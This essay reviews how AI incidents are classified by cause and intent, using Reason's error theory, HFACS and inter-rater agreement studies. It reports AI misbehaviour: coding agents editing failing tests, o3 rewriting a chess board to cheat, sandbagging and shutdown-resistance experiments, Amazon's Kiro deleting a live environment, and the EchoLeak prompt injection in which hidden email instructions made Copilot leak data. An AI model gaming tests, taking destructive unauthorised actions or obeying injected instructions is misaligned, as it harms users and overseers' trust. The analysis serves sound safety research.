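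Google DeepMind gives these shares only for non-compliant episodes, so they do not show that suspicion caused the failures. If Gemini was just as suspicious when it complied, suspicion would explain little. Other tests could understate non-compliance, since a model that recognises an evaluation may follow rules more carefully than in ordinary use. Studying real use does not entirely remove the problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found models that mistook genuine conversations for tests and adjusted their answers accordingly.

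### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A researcher can run an AI system through the same situation many times, which nobody can do with the hurried technician. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures have no consistent direction.

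The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty does not fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and tended to fail less consistently on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

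Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. An agent that acts in the world often cannot do this, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Variance resembles slips and bias resembles mistakes, but the match is imperfect. A person with the wrong dose formula will get the wrong dose every time, while someone who knows the right dose may occasionally write it down wrongly. But some slips are consistent, because habits cause many of them. The Welsh bus driver might have taken the low bridge on any day he drove a double-decker. Mistakes can also produce high variance, as when a model invents a different bad plan on each run.

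Violations can fall on either side. Suppose an agent should never edit a test but does so in a share p of its runs. With an edit scored as 1 and no edit as 0, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

Error-incoherence measures how predictable a failure is, but not whether the agent knew the rule. An agent that cheats in 5 per cent of its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.95, even if it carefully plans the cheating each time. One that cheats in 95 per cent has an error-incoherence of 0.05.

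Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training goal did not differ meaningfully from the intended one. They expect bias to dominate when developers train a capable model on a poorly specified goal. Reward hacking arises in those conditions, so their results are weak evidence against the view that models take shortcuts deliberately.

### Lessons from ape language

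Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, doubt that the evidence from research on scheming justifies the mental terms it uses. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

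Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Such a move doesn't break the rules of chess and may be an ordinary error.

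Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in which the researchers had told or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the models may only have been following instructions. For experiments with conflicting goals, they suggest a harmless comparison in which researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the finding does not depend on the frightening scenario.

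The four conditions answer part of this criticism because they specify what would count as evidence against a violation. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment included the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and its results weakened the more alarming interpretation. The incidents from X come from ordinary use rather than contrived scenarios, but they are still anecdotes, selected by people who found them worth posting.

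Summerfield and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs or intentions of its own, since it can play many roles. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed a desire to hurt anyone. Better controls would not answer this objection. The functional account can accept it, because the account applies to the model together with its prompt and tools. An agent playing a reckless engineer can delete a real database while representing the deletion as prohibited.

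The actor comparison is more damaging to claims about what a model tends to do. A violation under one prompt shows that the system can commit one, but not that it would do so under another prompt. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this tendency would require knowing how often a model could have schemed and did not. Such cases are hard to count because users seldom post screenshots of an agent obeying its instructions.

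## Who is the cause when people and AI act together?

When people and an AI system both contribute to an incident, a "human or AI" field usually has no single correct answer, and the entry depends on which decision the person classifying the incident treats as the cause. Accident investigators avoid this choice by recording failures at several levels, from the person at the controls up to senior management.

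The coding agent could edit its failing test because a developer had left the test files open to changes, and a reviewer may then have approved the code because the tests passed. The MIT scheme's "other" level now covers such interactions between people and AI, but the language model that labelled recorded incidents hardly ever applied it. Hoffmann's "failure of human oversight" also combines the human and AI contributions, but most schemes have no equivalent.

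### Active failures and latent conditions

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, divides the contributions to an accident into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system. It can be a slip, lapse, mistake or violation, and its effect is usually short-lived. A latent condition comes from an earlier decision by a designer, builder, manager or someone who writes procedures. It may make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting weakness, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. It can stay harmless for years until it combines with an active failure and local circumstances.

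Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. In this model, closing any one of those holes would have prevented the accident, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

Reason writes that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken, "but they need not be". For example, a manager might let coding agents change test files because the agents often have to write new tests. This decision is sensible but still leaves a weakness. An intent field has no good entry for the decision, because the manager made no error, broke no rule and wanted no harm.

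Reason contrasts this system approach with a person approach, which explains accidents by forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation. He grants that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and that managers have an interest in separating a worker's unsafe act from the institution's responsibility. But in practice, he argues, the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved. If a hospital dismisses a nurse but keeps the confusing labels, it can expect another nurse to make the same error. Similarly, a company that replaces an AI model but gives the new one the same permissions may see similar failures.

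### The four levels of HFACS

The Swiss cheese model does not specify what the holes are, which makes it hard to use in an investigation. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, set out to define them for aviation. They developed the original categories from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined them with data from other military and civilian organisations. The resulting scheme, HFACS, has four levels:

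| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people operating the aircraft | A pilot forgets to lower the landing gear |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Mental and physical state, coordination, readiness for work | A tired crew fails to communicate |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor guidance, badly planned operations, known problems left alone, supervisors' violations | A supervisor sends two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night |
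| Organisational influences | Resources, working climate, procedures | Management cuts the training budget |

The lowest level has two branches, errors and violations. Shappell and Wiegmann divide errors into skill-based, decision and perceptual errors, and violations into routine and exceptional ones. Skill-based errors include most slips and lapses, decision errors are roughly what Reason calls mistakes, and perceptual errors include a pilot's wrong response to a visual illusion.

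HFACS also places some rule-breaking at higher levels. A supervisor who knowingly lets an unqualified pilot fly commits a "supervisory violation", on the third level. If a pilot ignores the rules on rest before a flight, HFACS puts this under preconditions because it does not usually happen in the cockpit. An investigator who finds a routine violation must look further up for whoever failed to enforce the rule. In the case of the hurried technician who skipped a step, the investigator would therefore look at the technician's supervisor.

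In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River near Washington after its captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's warnings about the engine instruments. The captain's decision to continue the take-off was an unsafe act, and the poor communication was a precondition. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the pairing of the two pilots, a matter of supervision, may have been equally responsible, but the official report did not specifically address it. The number of upper-level failures identified using HFACS therefore depends on how far up the original investigators looked, whether or not two raters would choose the same categories.

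Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Because one accident can have several causes, subtracting these figures from 100 per cent does not give the share of accidents to which machines contribute.

### From pilots to AI agents

Ezell and colleagues carry this approach over to AI agents. They trace an incident through three types of factor, each of which needs different evidence:

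| Type of factor | What it covers | Example | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools | A change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations | Standing instructions, change logs, scaffolding logs |
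| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks its access to customers' orders | User's instructions, web pages and other inputs, details of the tools |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to write it again | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

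The third type is closest to the incident, and the other two help produce it. Ezell and colleagues illustrate its four parts with a coding assistant adding payments to a website. The assistant fails at observation if it overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate. It fails at understanding if it does not grasp that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly. It fails at decision-making if it builds its own form for card details when a more secure one is available, and at execution if it leaves out error-handling code.

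None of this requires the assistant to have a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as observable flaws in what an agent does, and use the categories to suggest hypotheses. An investigator can record that an agent overlooked a file without deciding whether it has anything like human attention.

Their list of cognitive errors has no category for violations, although they describe HFACS, whose lowest level includes one. The nearest entry is the wrong selection or prioritisation of goals, which would cover both an agent that edited a test despite a clear prohibition and one that misjudged which of two instructions took priority. Forgetting a goal has its own entry, so the list at least separates lapses from these two cases.

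Caution about attributing minds to machines does not explain the omission, because the functional test for a violation does not assume that an AI has a mind, and it uses the same logs and reasoning traces that Ezell and colleagues already ask for.

The framework also covers the people around the operator in less detail than HFACS does. Its system factors include developers' design choices, but it has no entry for a deadline that led a developer to skip a safety check, or for a user who approved an action without reading it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are incomplete, but these gaps are serious for incidents in which people and agents share the work.

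### An email with hidden instructions

One of their examples is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to its user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would then disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads is called prompt injection. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

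System, contextual and cognitive factors all contributed. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the malicious input or stop confidential data from reaching an outsider. The contextual factor was an inbox that anyone could write to and Copilot could read. At the cognitive level, Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

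The first possibility is an error of understanding. The second could be a violation, if Copilot also had a rule against following such commands. Ezell and colleagues could not decide between them from public information. To do so, they would need the email itself, the model's reasoning trace, and documents on Copilot's defences before and after the repair.

Suppose a criminal had used the flaw to steal data. Someone classifying the theft could choose "human, intentional" because of the attacker, "human, unintentional" because of Microsoft's engineers, or "AI" because Copilot released the data. Police would care most about the attacker, but anyone trying to prevent another theft would learn more from the other two causes, since Microsoft can add a filter or retrain a model but cannot stop strangers from sending email.

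The evidence may not last long enough for anyone to identify the cause of an incident. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

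In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track cloud spending, failed in one region of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times blamed the failure on an AI coding agent, while Amazon blamed a user.

According to GeekWire, which reported both sides, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

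Amazon replied in a public statement that the interruption was brief and that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. Someone had incorrectly set up a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved.

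The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

Kiro's permissions and its decision could both have caused the December outage. Either narrower permissions or a better decision would have kept Kiro from deleting the environment, though Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies the deletion. Amazon's argument that any tool could have misused the role is good evidence that the role was dangerous, but it does not show that an engineer with the same access would have deleted a live system. A fairer test of whether the AI made a difference would be to give Kiro and several engineers the same task and permissions on a copy of the system.

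The labels point to different repairs:

| Label | Implied fault | Implied repair | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "User error" | Engineers gave the tool too much access | Narrower permissions and more checks on engineers | Why did Kiro choose to delete the environment? |
| "AI malfunction" | Kiro made a bad decision | A better or more restricted tool | Why could Kiro carry out the decision? |

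The OECD's incident monitor uses the second label. Its machine-written entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the outage to a malfunction and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". If Amazon is right about the role, Kiro had technical permission to make them, though perhaps nobody meant to grant it. The changes would then be unauthorized only in the sense that no one had approved them specifically.

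"User error" is no more precise. The engineer who set up the role may have ticked the wrong box (a slip), wrongly believed that Kiro needed the access (a mistake), or knowingly granted overly broad access to save time (possibly a violation). Amazon does not specify which happened, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS never published its internal report on the cause.

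After the outage, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. These safeguards close a gap in the defences that would exist no matter who set up the role. Amazon explained the outage in the language of the person approach, but its fix is the kind that Reason's system approach recommends.

The choice of label also affected Amazon's business. GeekWire points out that AWS sells agentic tools, so a story about outages caused by AI was particularly unwelcome. Calling the cause "user error" protects the product and shifts attention from the company's decisions to an engineer's. The newspaper's sources may also have had interests, which readers cannot judge because the sources were anonymous. Such interests do not make a label wrong, but they are a reason to ask for the logs and check it.

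A second dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a wider effect than it should have.

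This is hard to accept as a description of the cause, because the AI tool produced the advice. The outdated wiki page, the tool's use of it, the engineer's trust in the answer and the weak limits on the damage all contributed. "AI" alone would also be a poor label, since a person who read the same page might have given the same advice.

Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". It also relays CNBC's report that Amazon deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the outages. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or protected a product, but either way, a database based on the final document would have recorded a different cause from one based on the draft.

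### Finding the agent at fault

A single culprit should be easier to find when several AI agents work together, because researchers have complete logs and nobody's reputation depends on the answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 such systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong.

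They were looking for the "decisive error". Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. The mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failed run into a success:

decisive(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise

If correcting any one of several mistakes would have saved the run, the earliest counts as the cause. This gives one answer per run, but choosing the earliest is a convention. Suppose one agent copies a wrong figure and a second agent, whose job is to check it, lets it through. The first agent counts as the cause only because it acted first. The definition also covers only agents, so a user who wrote a vague request or a developer who left out a safeguard can never count as the cause.

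Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the decisive error in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The table averages the results for GPT-4o over both groups of systems, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
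| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent was therefore right about half the time, and the best for identifying the step barely beat guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step fell to nearly zero. The three experts also found the task hard. They spent about 84 hours in total on the logs and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels, which they then discussed until they agreed.

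Later methods do better. Bi and colleagues use a tool that first turns a log into a graph of reasoning and actions. They report that it found the marked step in 25.4 to 77.8 per cent of runs on the automatically generated systems in the same data, and in 22.4 to 34.5 per cent on the hand-crafted system, which has longer logs. Both figures for the hand-crafted system are well above the 13.8 per cent that OpenAI's o1 reached there in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but even at its best the tool missed the marked step in about two-thirds of those runs.

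Bi and colleagues also question the rule that the earliest mistake counts as the cause, because capable agents often correct early mistakes. Their tool searches for the failure whose later effects best explain the bad result. In the example of the wrong figure, that could shift the blame to the agent that failed to check it.

Kim and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that each failure has one cause in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently marked every step they considered responsible in 289 logs and explained what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Some of these disagreements came from reasonable differences over strategy. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would let it start by writing code.

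The models' explanations closely matched the experts' when In and colleagues accepted several answers as correct and sampled each model several times. They conclude that the earlier scores were low mostly because of how the tests were designed. Test design is probably part of the reason, but a test that accepts more answers is also easier to pass, and some of the experts' disagreement may have been ordinary error. Their result is stronger evidence against a single correct answer than for the models' ability to diagnose failures well.

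Other researchers have only partly followed. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, the task is still to identify one responsible agent and one decisive step. *ASCon* (2026) also tests its method on a collection of more than 9,000 runs in which several agents can be at fault.

### The case for a simple field

A field that forces a choice between human and AI still has advantages. Someone with only a newspaper article can fill it in, whereas the upper levels of HFACS require an investigation. It also sorts incidents into distinct groups. If nearly every incident has some organisational influence behind it, as Reason's account implies, a database that recorded all such influences would list them for almost every incident, and researchers would learn little from the total.

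Totals can be useful even when many of the individual labels are wrong. For the hand-crafted system, Zhang and colleagues compared how often the experts and the models held each agent responsible. All three methods matched the experts in finding a web-browsing agent responsible most often, although they often picked the wrong agent in a particular run. A developer could therefore have used the totals to decide correctly which agent to improve first.

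This works only if the wrong labels are not too biased in one direction. A model's labeling mistakes may partly cancel out over many logs. But if companies that sell AI tools regularly prefer "user error", their mistakes will not cancel out, and collecting more incidents will only make the biased total look more reliable.

The other attraction of an entity field is that it can show who must fix the problem. It does so when the last person or system to act is also the one best placed to prevent a repetition, as when a model gives dangerous advice and needs retraining. In the Copilot example, the last person to act before the leak would be an attacker, but Microsoft was responsible for the repair.

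Two entries would be almost as simple as one, and each would still be easy to count. The first would record who or what made the last decision before the harm, and the second who created the conditions that let that decision do harm. For the December outage, the entries based on the Financial Times's account would be "AI" and then "human". Based on Amazon's account, the second would also be "human", but the first would be blank, showing that Amazon had not explained in its statement who or what made the last decision.

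## Do raters agree on intent and cause?

Trained raters usually agree on the causes of an accident more often than chance, but it is still unclear how well they agree on intent in AI incidents. The main test, a pilot study for the MIT AI Incident Tracker, combined intent with two other fields in a single score. Studies of HFACS, the four-level scheme for coding aviation accidents, are older and often larger, and their results range from good to poor.

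### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters label ten incidents as follows:

| | Second rater: intentional | Second rater: unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: intentional | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| First rater: unintentional | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They agree on seven incidents, so exact agreement is 70 per cent. But they would have agreed on some incidents even if neither had read the reports. The first rater uses both labels equally often, so the expected agreement by chance is

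(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A common scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Kappa can fall while exact agreement rises. Suppose both raters call nine of the ten incidents unintentional, but each picks a different incident as the intentional one. They now agree on eight incidents. Chance agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. This low value is reasonable because the raters never agreed that any particular incident was intentional.

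### The MIT pilot

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used the same reports and instructions as the language models and could not use outside information. Each incident needed three causal ratings, for a total of 30. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

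MIT compared eight language models with this consensus, using the two reviewers' agreement before their discussion as the baseline. On the causal fields, every model exceeded the baseline "comfortably" without any changes to the instructions. MIT concluded that these fields were the easiest for the models across the five taxonomies.

The causal score pools entity, intent and timing, and timing is usually easy. About 97 per cent of the incidents that carry MIT labels in the AI Incident Database are post-deployment. Two raters who assigned timing at random in that proportion would still agree about 94 per cent of the time. Easy agreement on timing can therefore hide weaker agreement on the other two fields, as these invented results for ten incidents show:

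| Field | Matches in case A | Matches in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | 10 |
| Entity | 7 | 10 |
| Intent | 7 | 4 |
| Pooled score | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

A pooled score of 80 per cent could therefore occur with 70 per cent agreement on intent, or with 40 per cent. The effect may have been smaller in the pilot, because its sample may have included more pre-deployment cases than usual. MIT took one incident from each of its seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common, rather than drawing incidents at random.

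MIT also measured only exact agreement on the causal fields. It calculated a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, for two ordered scales, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Ordinary Cohen's kappa does not need ordered levels, so MIT could have reported it for each causal field, although ten incidents would give only a rough estimate. If two raters agree on seven of ten randomly chosen incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate of agreement is about 40 to 89 per cent.

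The baseline also favours the models. Suppose the reviewers agree on seven of ten labels, then discuss the other three and choose the first reviewer's label for two and the second's for one. The first reviewer then matches the consensus on nine labels and the second on eight. A model that matches it on eight beats the baseline of seven but does no better than either reviewer. Comparing each reviewer's original labels with the consensus would also be slightly unfair, because the reviewers helped to write it. It would be better to compare the models with a third person who took no part in the discussion.

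Even if the model agreed perfectly with the reviewers' consensus, the labels could still be wrong, because agreement shows only that the model and the reviewers apply the definitions consistently. For example, raters who had only the first news stories about the Uber crash might all have blamed the car's vision system and missed the disabled emergency brake.

Consistency matters for a database that relabels its whole collection, because a trend based on an inconsistent model's labels could partly reflect random changes in its answers. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average across the five taxonomies, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 69 per cent. But a model can also score well by making the same mistake every time, such as treating a company's goal as the software's own.

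*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a similar result from another small test, on a different task. People and a language model judged whether reports matched a specified subject and type of harmful event. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, kappa averaged 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the model and a person. These averages come from only three to six pairs, and the paper calls the exercise a sanity check. Deciding whether a report concerns an injury is also easier than deciding what someone expected to happen.

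### Four decades of error categories, uneven agreement

Human error coding has a longer record of such tests. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers on HFACS and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Wiegmann and Shappell had designed HFACS, so they had a stake in the result. Cohen (2017), in *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings*, gives the figures behind the review and notes that testing reliability was the main aim of only six of the 14 papers.

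The results of those six differ widely. Li and Harris (2006) had two raters code 1,762 causal factors from military aviation accidents after ten hours of training. Agreement between the raters averaged 88.8 per cent, with a kappa of 0.67. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS in air traffic control and found agreement of only about 40 per cent between raters. When raters coded the same material again later, they matched their own earlier labels 44.6 per cent of the time.

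A second study of military air traffic control, Olsen's *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), also found low agreement, even among experts. Seven people trained themselves with a workbook and coded the findings of 14 incident reports. According to Cohen, the air traffic controllers agreed on 36.1 per cent and the human factors specialists on 34.5 per cent.

Compared with figures for a two-level field, these percentages look worse than they are. If raters used all 19 categories of the original HFACS equally often, they would agree by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. Agreement of 40 per cent would then give a kappa of about 0.37, close to the 0.4 that two raters reach with 70 per cent agreement on two equally common labels. A kappa of 0.37 is still low for a scheme meant to guide accident prevention.

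Cohen attributes the differences in agreement mainly to training, the number of items and changes to the original scheme. The studies with the lowest agreement also reported the least training. Adding categories gives raters more ways to disagree. Agreement also depends on the task. Some raters received a list of causes to classify, while others first had to find the causes in a narrative. People who label AI incidents from news stories usually have to both find and classify the causes, which is harder.

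### Agreement about what did not happen

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed the review in a letter to the journal. He argued that three of the studies it called reliable had high overall scores only because raters agreed in rejecting codes that clearly did not apply. By his count, five of the six dedicated studies found HFACS unreliable.

All three studies used the US Department of Defense's version, which adds 147 detailed codes to the main categories. Suppose two raters each select five codes and have only one in common. They disagree on eight codes and agree on the other 139, which gives exact agreement of 95 per cent, although they share only one of the nine causes that either found. Codes that are easy to reject raise this score, much as timing can raise MIT's.

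In one of the disputed studies, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* by O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 22 military officers coded an aviation incident. Cohen lists an average kappa of 0.76 for the study, using a type of kappa that does not adjust for how often raters actually use each label. But for the codes that raters selected, they agreed that a code was causal in a mean of only 22.5 per cent of cases.

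Shappell replied that the user had added the detailed codes and they were not part of HFACS, so poor agreement on them did not discredit the main categories. That is a reasonable defence of the original scheme, but it does not improve the overall scores for the expanded one. Burnham also reported that the Air Force had stopped using the codes for its less serious ground mishaps in October 2015 because they were unreliable. Shappell thought cutting the number of codes would have been wiser.

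### Can trained people recognise a violation?

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence on separate types of error and violation. After a two-day workshop, 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes from real accidents, five for each of the 19 categories. Two weeks later, 59 of them classified the same causes again.

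The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle many raters. Cohen reports an alpha of 0.79 for the four levels of HFACS and 0.67 for the 19 categories. The next table gives the results for the categories of unsafe acts:

| Category | Alpha between raters | Average alpha for the same rater two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Routine violation | 0.76 | 0.82 |
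| Perceptual error | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Exceptional violation | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Raters therefore agreed more on both types of violation than on skill-based and decision errors, which roughly correspond to slips and mistakes. This is some evidence that people can recognise violations reliably. However, the figures do not show how often raters confused violations with errors, or one type of error with another.

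Conditions also favoured agreement, because the researchers had already extracted each cause and chosen it for clarity, so raters did not have to work out from a long report whether anyone had known the rule. Even so, fewer than half of the raters chose the expected category for six of the causes. In one, an electrical operator "got distracted by an external noise and forgot to take readings". Most raters chose skill-based error, but many chose the physical environment because of the noise, or the operator's mental state because of the distraction, which were also real parts of what happened.

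### Instructions and missing facts

A better definition would settle some disagreements over AI incidents, while others depend on evidence that news reports rarely contain:

| Disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal counts | Naver's software ranked the shops, but the aim was Naver's | An instruction to record whose goal it was |
| Which step is the cause | The wrong match in Ningbo, or the decision to shame people automatically | An instruction to choose the last decision, or to record both |
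| What to do when evidence is thin | CSET's first scheme used "unclear", while Hoffmann assumed "unintentional" | An instruction on the default |
| What people expected | Whether Starbucks managers foresaw the disruption to workers' lives | Internal documents or testimony |
| What an agent was responding to | Whether Replit's agent still had the instruction to freeze changes | A log of its inputs and reasoning |

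*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on CSET's experience of having two people annotate each incident. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions that directed annotators to the essential details. These changes reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators' cultural and personal experiences differ.

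Double annotation can show that a definition is vague, but it doesn't fill in missing facts. If neither annotator knows what Starbucks managers expected, both may make the same guess. Telling annotators to choose "unintentional" whenever they are in doubt would make them agree more often, but it wouldn't add any information about the managers. Telling them to choose "unclear" instead could raise agreement just as much, and that label would be accurate.

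Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can obtain. If a company holds a log that it has not published, a duty to report incidents could help. But the system may never have recorded the relevant inputs, or someone may have destroyed the records. Even a complete log may not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because that depends on events that did not take place.

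Written reasons can help editors tell these problems apart. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy record passages from the reports and explain their choices, and later editors can raise or lower the confidence of a label. The MIT tracker's tool also stores a short justification for each decision. In spot-checks, Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, found that about 20 per cent of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and traced some of the larger gaps to sparse or inconsistent reports. Editors could check intent labels in the same way. If one annotator calls the Starbucks case intentional because side effects count and another calls it unintentional because they do not, the editor should clarify the definition. If the annotators disagree because they made different guesses about what the managers knew, the editor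 should mark intent as unclear until someone finds out.

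## What decisions depend on the label?

When people make errors or break rules, the label can determine what an organisation changes, whether it punishes anyone, and whether a person can report the act without penalty. For AI systems, the label mainly helps people choose a repair. Under EU rules on AI incidents, companies are asked about causes, but their duty to report does not depend on intent.

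### Remedies for errors and violations

The physician who wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 already knew the right dose, so more training would have done little. A prescribing system that flags unusual doses could catch the slip. The junior doctor who didn't know that kidney patients need a different dose made a mistake and needed information. The British shunters who stood between moving wagons knew the rule and the danger. They needed couplings they could connect without breaking the rule.

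Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes a confidential questionnaire that British Airways introduced in 1992. It asked pilots whether a slip or a mistake had occurred, and listed different possible causes for each. The causes for slips and lapses included tiredness, time pressure and the layout of the flight deck. Those for mistakes included misleading manuals and insufficient training.

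The pilots did not understand the categories well, and the airline's analysts doubted some of the answers. In 1995 the airline switched to open questions in plain language and had about a dozen volunteer analysts classify the replies, which made the analysis much more reliable. The categories were still useful for choosing remedies, but the pilots who had made the errors were not the best people to apply them.

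The right remedy for a violation depends on the motive. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, sorts people who violate procedures into four groups: those who thought the procedure would not get the job done, those who thought a shortcut was better for the company, those who thought it was better for themselves, and those who did not care about procedures. Rewriting the procedure might help the first group, but would probably do little for the last.

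Reason cites Willem Albert Wagenaar's observation that training people to judge risks does little good once a wrong way of working has become a habit, because they no longer take the risk deliberately. Supervisors then have to correct the habit on the job.

### Reason's culpability tree

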